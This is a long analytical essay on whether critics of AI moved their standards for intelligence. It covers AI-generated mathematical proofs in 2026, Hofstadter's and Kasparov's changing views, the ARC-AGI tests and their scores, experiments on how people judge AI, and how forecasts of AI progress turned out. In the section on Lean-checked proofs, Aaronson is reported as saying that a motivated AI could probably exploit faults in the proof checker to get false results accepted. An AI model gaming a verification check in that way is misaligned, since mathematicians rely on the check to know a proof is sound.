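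No finite number of examples could have settled this question, because the proof has to rule out every possible method of the permitted kind. Experts had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It is hard to think of problems with deep, heavily branching search trees if these do not have them. Concluding that the trees were shallower than they looked because machines solved the problems would reduce the residual class to whatever machines have not solved yet, and it could not be used to predict anything. The fairer reading is that Gowers described a real difficulty, and that within about three months models were solving problems that seemed to have it.

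### The race for high-ranking curves

The "only search" description was still largely accurate in November for one well-known contest. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate its infinite families of solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for curves with higher ranks.

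Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. People using AI have since found thousands more curves of rank at least 30 or 31. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports an estimate that they have searched about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32.

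All these discoveries use a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to get curves likely to have high rank. So even here the search is guided, but a person supplied the main part of that guidance. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who has led much of the AI search, has since found several other surfaces that work. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected some unpublished general method to produce a new record every week, but none appeared.

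A critic who predicted in August that faster search would raise the record a little but leave the main question open would have been right so far. The prediction holds because it is limited to one method and one question. It would have been badly wrong as a prediction about AI in mathematics that autumn.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

As the ceiling claim became harder to defend, many critics turned to the worth claim. Twenty-five Fields medallists signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that Tao (2026) posted three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They grant that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

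The signatories argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then studied the new ideas, simplified them and connected them to earlier work, until the result was fit for a student textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce verdicts of "true" or "false" faster than anyone can do this work. They also complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to the people whose work the model used.

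The worry depends on AI solving hard problems, since otherwise it couldn't flood the field with solutions. It therefore doesn't imply that AI will fail at any mathematical problem, and it would become more serious if the machines improved and their explanations did not.

De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical version of the argument about the Riemann proof. They say a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. Proofs written by people often have gaps and small mistakes, but other mathematicians can understand the proofs well enough to fix them. Nobody can do this with the millions of lines of Lean code in the Riemann proof, so readers have to trust the checker, which can have faults. Aaronson noted that such faults had let people prove that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit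 them. He still expected the proof to stand, and wrote that by 20 November no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting, while several without one had.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that someone who accepted the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had accepted the proof would lack the insight that a reader gets from a good textbook proof. Mathematicians had much the same argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem. But the introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's essay goes on to conclude that mathematics seems not to be under threat after all, which does not follow. Even if a proof has to give people insight, and the Lean code therefore isn't one, the code would still establish that the hypothesis is true. Defining "proof" this way also does not limit what machines will establish next.

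The claim about the worth of AI proofs also depends partly on when they are judged. Soon after the unit distance result, Sawin raised its exponent from 1 + 10^-38 to 1.014. He could hardly have done so without learning something from the result. Leech and colleagues list a follow-up that appeared within days of the partial Riemann result. Moshkovitz, despite her complaints, thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Mathematicians have learned much less from the full Riemann proof so far, and Aaronson expects they will probably need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

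Some mathematicians went further and objected to companies solving the problems at all. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI in a statement, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson called this kind of position untenable because it gives no reason why holding back would benefit the public as well as mathematicians' careers. He also argued that it violates the principle that anybody may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that nobody could enforce it once ordinary subscribers had similar models.

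These are good replies to a demand that companies stop, but they don't answer the medallists' argument. Someone can accept that anybody may work on an open problem and still think that unread proofs are a poor substitute for understanding. Aaronson largely agrees. He wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do something new.

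By December some mathematicians were arguing about what people should do if proving theorems no longer requires them. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to the question "What will happen to mathematics?" because it implies that mathematicians are spectators. His argument, which does not assume that any problem is beyond machines, is that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen and take charge of deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

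## Whether the standards for intelligence moved

Supporters of AI often accuse its critics of moving the goalposts, meaning that the critics choose another test of intelligence after a machine passes the first. To prove this, an accuser must show that the same person or group stated one standard before a machine met it and a different one afterwards.

Much of the apparent change in standards was disagreement between critics. In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match, and *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review, quoted several experts on what this meant. Searle said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Douglas Hofstadter named music and literature. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked, "what's the new arbitrary measure?", and suggested Go, or a tax return that survives an audit. After the 1997 match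 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed writing fiction, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. These proposals came from different people, but read in order they can look like a single standard that moved from chess to Go to novels. Searle, for example, had never said that chess was the test. McDermott complained in 1997 that many people were rushing to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent, but showing that any of them had changed their standard would require checking what they had said before.

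A whole field could also have moved its standards. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber wrote in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that people once treated arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as signs of human intelligence, and stopped once machines did them better. This is only partly true, because standard intelligence tests still ask people to do arithmetic and repeat strings of digits. One reason, which Pothos and Widdows mention in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), is that people with a larger working memory also tend to reason better. Nobody has grounds to assume the same about a computer's memory, so psychologists can keep the memory test for people and reject it for machines without being inconsistent.

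### Hofstadter

Hofstadter is the best-known individual case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", and might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. He thought that real intelligence requires the ability to step back from a task, and that a program with that ability could not be confined to chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Eliot Hearst, a chess champion and psychologist, had persuaded Hofstadter that programs without a human grasp of patterns would never reach the top. This was close to Dreyfus's argument about zeroing in.

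By 1996 he had changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the Times. He now believed a program could play chess without thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He no longer ranked chess with music and literature, which he said deal with emotions such as resignation and joy.

Hofstadter had put forward both chess and music as standards in advance, and he dropped chess when it failed, though the change can look like moving the standard. His 1979 book included a separate speculation about what a program would need in order to write beautiful music. He also openly admitted his mistake about chess, telling a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

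The other soon came into doubt too, when a program called EMI, by the composer David Cope, wrote mazurkas in the style of Chopin. At the Eastman School of Music, Hofstadter had a pianist play one of them alongside a little-known mazurka by Chopin, and many of the faculty picked EMI's as the real one. Hofstadter could have discounted the result because imitating an existing style is weaker evidence than writing original music would be, but he told the Google meeting that EMI had terrified him.

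Hofstadter criticised early language models harshly, but in an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) he described the trauma of seeing "your most core beliefs" collapse. He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still frightened. In the 1990s he had written an essay about humanity's successors called "Who will be we, in 2493?", but he had since changed the date to 2093 and was wondering about 2033.

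Hofstadter can fear AI without thinking that chatbots are conscious. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus reprints a sceptical letter from Hofstadter to a reader who thought one might be. Hofstadter's fear is about what machines will be able to do, and he has repeatedly given up his earlier views about the limits of their abilities.

Davis, one of Hofstadter's defenders, did worse by this test. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, he admitted that events had disproved the chess prediction but argued that Hofstadter was right "in a deeper sense". Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak, the ability Hofstadter had written about. Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame this advantage. But if Kasparov's win was evidence for the view, his loss to Deep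 Blue fifteen months later should have counted against it.

### Kasparov

Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue went up and then down. Before the matches he had said, "No computer will ever beat me," according to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*. In the first game in 1996, Deep Blue gave up a pawn for what looked like a long-term advantage, which he had thought no computer would do. Kasparov (1996), in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, says he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table.

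He was reassured to learn later that the program had calculated every line to the point where it won the pawn back, six moves on, so by its calculations there was no sacrifice. He asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons from a person's, and left the question open. He concluded that Deep Blue had "a weird kind" of intelligence, inefficient and inflexible.

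This essay is an example of the AI effect, but Kasparov also had a practical reason to care how the machine worked. Once he knew that Deep Blue relied on calculation, he avoided positions that gave it anything concrete to calculate towards, and he didn't lose another game in the match. From how the machine worked, he had correctly inferred what it couldn't do. He thought he had a few years left before it caught up, but Deep Blue won the rematch a little over a year later.

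Kasparov praised the machine more highly after he lost to it in 1997. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, he credited it with "a very human sense of danger" for turning down a short-term advantage, and thought the achievement might deserve a Nobel Prize. The praise is hard to interpret because he suspected that a human had intervened, and in the same article he called on IBM to disclose how the program worked.

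By 2010 Kasparov's tone had changed. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Deep Blue had not changed since 1997, but a $50 program for a home computer could now crush most grandmasters. He also lowered his opinion of chess, writing in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022) that brute force had been enough because the game is "deep but not deep enough". In remarks quoted by Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, he said that brute computing force now rules AI, and that nobody could have conceived how far AI would improve.

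Strictly, Kasparov did not move the goalposts either. In 1989 he said that a machine able to beat the champion would have to understand literature and people. When a machine won without understanding either, he rightly dropped that claim, and he did not replace it with another test in these essays. But he can be criticised for describing the same games so differently.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a standard meant to avoid these reversals. He argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its makers can build in knowledge or give the machine enormous amounts of practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, but a chess program can play well without being good at learning.

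Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task adds to a system's score in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the knowledge of the task the system starts with, experience is the information it receives while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems master the same unfamiliar game, each starting with 10 units of knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the first scores 50 times as high.

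Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet also made a practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule, such as filling every area enclosed by a green line with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, and the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers should help little.

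The test resisted brute force less well than it was designed to. In a 2020 competition, the best entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mainly by trying combinations of ready-made grid operations. Chollet and colleagues reported this weakness in *ARC Prize 2024*, about two weeks before OpenAI announced a high score on the test.

### Two disputes about search

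In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had the language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, kept those that reproduced the puzzle's example pairs, and had the model revise promising failures. This method solved 50% of a public set of puzzles.

Some readers took this as proof that language models could reason after all, and others called it brute force. The method was search, but with strong guidance, since 8,000 blind guesses would almost never include the right program. Chollet welcomed the result as an example of program search guided by a language model, an approach he had already recommended.

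Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. At that rate, getting from 50% to the 85% that the ARC Prize competition required for its main award through more of the same search would take about 26 million programs per puzzle.

In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that had not been published. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced such results. He guessed that o3 searched through possible lines of reasoning, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches through moves. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said o3 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

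The label mattered because Chollet had long argued that enlarging language models would not give them this ability. If o3 was an ordinary language model with more training, its result was evidence against his view. If it had an added search procedure, he could still be right. Here "search" counted in a system's favor, as it did when Graepel and LeCun said that language models cannot reason without it. OpenAI had not published enough for outsiders to settle the question. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a reasoning model can search while it writes, and the two scores were obtained with 6 and 1,024 samples per puzzle.

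Chollet's guess about the mechanism protected his earlier view, and a critic can fairly object that he made it after seeing the result. But he did not use it to belittle o3, and he also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the next version of the test, on which a smart person would score over 95% without training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 3% on that test.

### Why the scores come with costs

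The organisation that runs the tests, also called ARC Prize, publishes what each result cost. Without a limit on computing, a solver could try every short program until one fitted the examples, and its score would not measure how efficiently it worked. Schaul and colleagues had found the same fault in an earlier mathematical definition of intelligence, which scores two systems equally if they act identically, even if one needs infinitely more computing to choose its actions. They also warned against simply adjusting a score for the resources used, since a system that makes fast random guesses could then do well.

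Reporting the score and the cost separately avoids that problem. In December 2025, for example, ARC Prize (2025) listed a competition entry at 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 a puzzle and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle.

ARC Prize set a $10,000 spending limit for its public leaderboard in June 2024, before o3's results came out. It therefore did not add cost to play down o3, although cost is not part of Chollet's formula, which counts knowledge and experience. The model scored 75.7% within the limit and 87.5% in a run that exceeded it.

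### What each version added

| Version | What the solver must do | Early score | Score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (best entry, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several rules, or apply a rule differently depending on context | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, without instructions | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

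ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but left out puzzles that simple program search could solve. It also changed what "easy for humans" meant. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the hidden puzzles of the first version and scored 97% and 98%. For the second, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. This standard is much looser, because if ten people each have a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will solve it about 99% of the time. People as a group can therefore solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but a typical person might score well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8%.

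ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can explore, work out the goal and plan. It also counts the player's actions, so trying everything lowers the score. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the model Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Such large drops would be surprising if the new version had only repeated the old one with harder puzzles, so they support the claim that it tests a different ability.

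The two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize explains that the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapted one uses the developer's own methods to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. The choice of harness made an even larger difference for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% for $26,000 on the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Much of the shortfall on the standard harness evidently came from trouble keeping track of earlier work, not from an inability to learn the games.

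GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of the levels, so it did not win by trying everything in the game. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation. It may still have searched among possible plans before acting, as a person can.

Enthusiasts can shift standards too. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, although the people who built the test made no such claim. ARC Prize published both the 99.9% and 62.7% scores on the day the model launched, and quoting either one alone is equally selective.

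### When changing a test is learning

A system's success on a test can reveal that the test was poor. The classic case is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse had been reading people's faces, and that it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell compares the horse to an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams but could also answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers.

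It would be foolish to refuse to revise such tests, and this applies to chess as a test of intelligence too. Until Deep Blue, everyone who played at Kasparov's level could also learn languages and hold a conversation, so it was reasonable to expect the abilities to go together.

But Pfungst ran an experiment in which the horse failed, rather than declaring that arithmetic no longer required intelligence. Someone who revises a test should likewise be able to identify a fault in the old one beyond the fact that a machine passed it. They should also state the new standard before any machine meets it, and say what result would count as a pass.

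ARC-AGI-2 does well by this rule, because its designers had described the weakness of the first version before o3's high score. So does ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize was already publishing lessons from a preview of it in August 2025, when no model was close to passing ARC-AGI-2. Gowers's request for a proof as surprising as the cap set solution also came in advance, though people could disagree about whether a given proof is that surprising. Davis's defence of Hofstadter fails, because no chess result could have counted against it. Searle's standard has not moved, but no performance could meet it, so it is no use for judging what machines can do.

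Mitchell's own case is harder to decide. In 2021 she said that machines could not transfer their brilliance to tasks outside their training. She gave the example of a program that mastered an Atari game but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Reminded of this in July 2026, after a model had used number theory to refute the unit distance conjecture, she called combining ideas in that way creative and admitted that she "never would've dreamed" of such progress. But she no longer knew how to apply the idea of transfer to a system "trained on everything". Nobody can show that a task is new to a model without knowing what was in its training data, which leaves her 2021 claim without a test. One of her own principles for assessing AI, writing new variations of a task to see whether the model still succeeds, may offer a remedy.

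The rule has no end point, so a critic could follow it honestly and keep proposing good new tests forever as machines pass them. Chollet suggested an end point in his post about o3, writing that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, it had not arrived in 2026, because models still made mistakes on picture questions that people reliably answer correctly.

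Designers who look for tasks that current models fail will nearly always report low scores at first, so those scores are weak evidence of a lasting limit. How long models take to score well is more informative. On ARC-AGI-1 it took five years, until o3's result. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 twenty months after the test's release, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with the adapted harness, six months after that test's release. Anyone who proposes a fourth version should expect models to solve it quickly too, unless they can explain why it will be different.

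## Experiments, surveys and forecasts about how people judge AI

Hofstadter and Kasparov changed their minds in public, but a few famous cases cannot show whether people in general think less of a program once they know how it works. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought they do. He wrote in *ELIZA* (1966) that once somebody explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". In his account, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Turing had made a similar point in "Intelligent Machinery", where he wrote that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it. He later wanted the judges in the Turing test not to be experts on machines.

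Weizenbaum hoped people would reassess his own program, ELIZA, in this way. ELIZA held typed conversations by looking for keywords and rearranging the user's words according to fixed rules. One rule turned any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X?" That reply suits "I am very unhappy these days" but not "I am 35 years old". A reader who knows the rule can predict the failure, so in ELIZA's case the lower opinion is also more accurate. To test the "only search" objection in the same way, researchers would need to measure both whether an explanation lowers people's estimates and whether it makes them more accurate.

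### Explaining how a language model works

No experiment seems to have tested the phrase "only search". Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with no background in computing to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fully language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as reasoning, remembering and feeling tired.

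If Weizenbaum was right, people who watched the machine video should have given lower ratings than people who watched nothing. There was no reliable sign of this. Only the companion video changed the ratings, and it raised them.

| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (such as reasoning) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (such as holding beliefs or having intentions) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
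| Physiological (such as feeling tired) | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The machine video did affect other attitudes, mostly in the opposite direction to what Weizenbaum described. Its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

The researchers could still have missed a small drop, because they chose a sample large enough to detect differences of about half a standard deviation. The emotional and physiological ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, so a large drop in them would probably have shown up. But language models basically work by predicting the next word, not by searching, and the participants rated what a model is like, not which problems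 they expected it to solve.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and got similar results. This time the participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta about as often as people who had watched nothing, roughly three-quarters of the time. But they were more sensitive to the contradictions, agreeing with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. The video seems to have made them more careful about particular answers without lowering their general opinion of the model.

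Seeing Theta's answers had a clearer effect on opinions in some groups. Among people who had watched the tool video, those who used Theta first rated the cognitive capacities of systems like it at 4.79, compared with 5.33 for those who gave their ratings before using it. Ratings after use were similarly lower in the companion group, but not reliably lower across all the video groups combined.

The average rating for the five cognitive capacities included in both experiments also fell, from 5.58 to 5.22, even though language models had improved a good deal in the nine months between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. That would loosely fit Weizenbaum's remark, but familiarity includes experience of a model's mistakes as well as knowledge of how it works. The two experiments also used different participants, recruited under slightly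 different rules.

### Changing the description

Other experiments have varied what people read about a system without explaining how it works. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) reports two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, of the terms used for automated decision-making systems. The choice of term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Calling a system "search" might well affect people's judgments too.

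But wording does not always make a difference. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared humanlike and non-humanlike descriptions of fictitious products. Across 954 people, neither kind of description won more trust overall, and the type of product seemed to matter more. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant with one or three functions, either with or without a brief rationale. The rationale did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. But a brief rationale explains much less than a full account of how a program works, so this result is weak evidence about whether such an account makes a program seem less intelligent.

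A simple experiment could directly test whether the "only search" objection lowers people's estimates of a program's abilities. Two groups would see the same solved problem and the same record of past successes, but only one would read that the program had searched through candidates. Both would then rate the program's intelligence and estimate its chance of solving a specific new problem. A third group could also read how many candidates the program tried. Until someone runs such an experiment, the effect is a plausible guess.

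### What people value in themselves

In 2023, the psychologists Santoro and Monin used the term "AI effect" in a second sense, to mean a change in what people regard as essentially human. Their five studies had 5,111 participants in all. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic and language, and those people think it lacks, such as having a personality or morality.

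In the main experiment, as Stanford GSB describes it, around 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, including personality, morality and relationships.

This is good evidence that news of AI's progress can change what people value in themselves, and the result resembles Tesler's remark about people who define humanity by its unique intelligence. It is weaker evidence for the AI effect in the older sense, because participants rated how essential an attribute is to humanity, not whether using it takes intelligence. Someone can decide that morality matters more to being human without thinking less of a machine that uses logic. The article was also about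 what AI can do, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a machine's success from the effect of learning how it succeeded.

People do not always respond by distinguishing themselves more sharply from machines. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that when autonomous agents show social and emotional skills, people see a humanlike mind in them and then judge real people, particularly employees, as less human. The effect weakened when the agents had abilities no person could have. So machines may lower people's standing when they resemble people and raise it when they are obviously different. No one in these experiments judged a chess program, though one that examines millions of positions a second would seem to count as obviously different.

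### Knowledge and enthusiasm

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied something closer to Weizenbaum's remark about magic. Using data from several countries and six further studies, they found that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it, seemingly because they are more likely to see it as magical. People in four surveys had expected those who know less to be less willing.

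Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain this link, although it looks like what Weizenbaum described. People who know more about AI may lose some of their enthusiasm for it without lowering their estimate of what it can do, and only a lower estimate would make them slow to recognise a new capability. Comparing people who already differ in knowledge also cannot show the effect of a particular explanation, since they may differ in many other ways.

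### The ELIZA effect

People can also credit a machine with too much, as in the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding or feelings to a program because it talks like a person. In the same paper, Weizenbaum described how this happens. He had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. People made the same assumption about ELIZA, supplied the background knowledge and insight themselves, and then felt understood.

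People don't need to converse with something to attribute goals to it. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* reviews evidence that people attribute goals and intentions to robots, and notes that they do the same with animals and with simple shapes moving on a screen. This can help them make sense of unfamiliar behaviour and predict what will happen next. McDermott's grandmaster, for example, might reasonably say that a chess program "wants" to attack the king.

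Researchers have begun to identify what leads people to see consciousness in modern chatbots. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) asked people to judge passages written by a language model. Passages in which the AI expressed emotions of its own were strongly associated with higher ratings for consciousness, while passages that showed empathy were not. Expressions of emotion are poor evidence of consciousness because they are easy to produce. ELIZA could print "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" by following a rule. Participants differed a great deal in which features they associated with consciousness, and the study sorted them into seven groups.

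Chen and colleagues' videos allow a rough comparison of the two biases. In both experiments, a few minutes of video describing language models as companions raised the ratings, but videos of similar length describing them as machines did not reliably lower them. This suggests that it is easier to persuade people to attribute a mind to a model than to dissuade them, although many of the ratings were already too low to fall much further.

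These ratings cannot show which group was right, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a language model has intentions. Someone could also make both mistakes, by believing that a chatbot is fond of them and that it will never prove a new theorem, though the second belief is easier to check.

### How forecasts of AI turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with what happened. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that followed.

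| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
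| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Both groups were still surprised in the same direction each time, the superforecasters more than the experts.

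The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. So a general habit of underestimating technology doesn't explain the AI forecasts. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had been settled. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

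Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a later set of forecasts, including his own. He writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, so he was not a sceptic.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
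| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

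Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did worse. The largest error, about 28 years, is in the last row and came from people who had published at the leading AI conferences.

However, answers to such questions vary a good deal with who is asked and how. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from another Forecasting Research Institute project, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That implies the chance reaches 50% before 2040, at least 14 years earlier than the AI researchers' date. Part of the difference may come from counting substantial help as well as complete solutions. Even so, the panel's experts expected far slower progress than the leaders of AI companies warned of.

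Some forecasts of AI progress a year ahead were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. Their one clear miss was a cybersecurity test, on which they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by late 2026.

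Some forecasts were also too optimistic, but by months. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. Todd concludes that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

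### Why most forecasts were too low

None of this shows that the "only search" objection caused the low forecasts. A probability alone doesn't reveal the forecaster's reasons, and someone who expects slow progress may never have thought about search.

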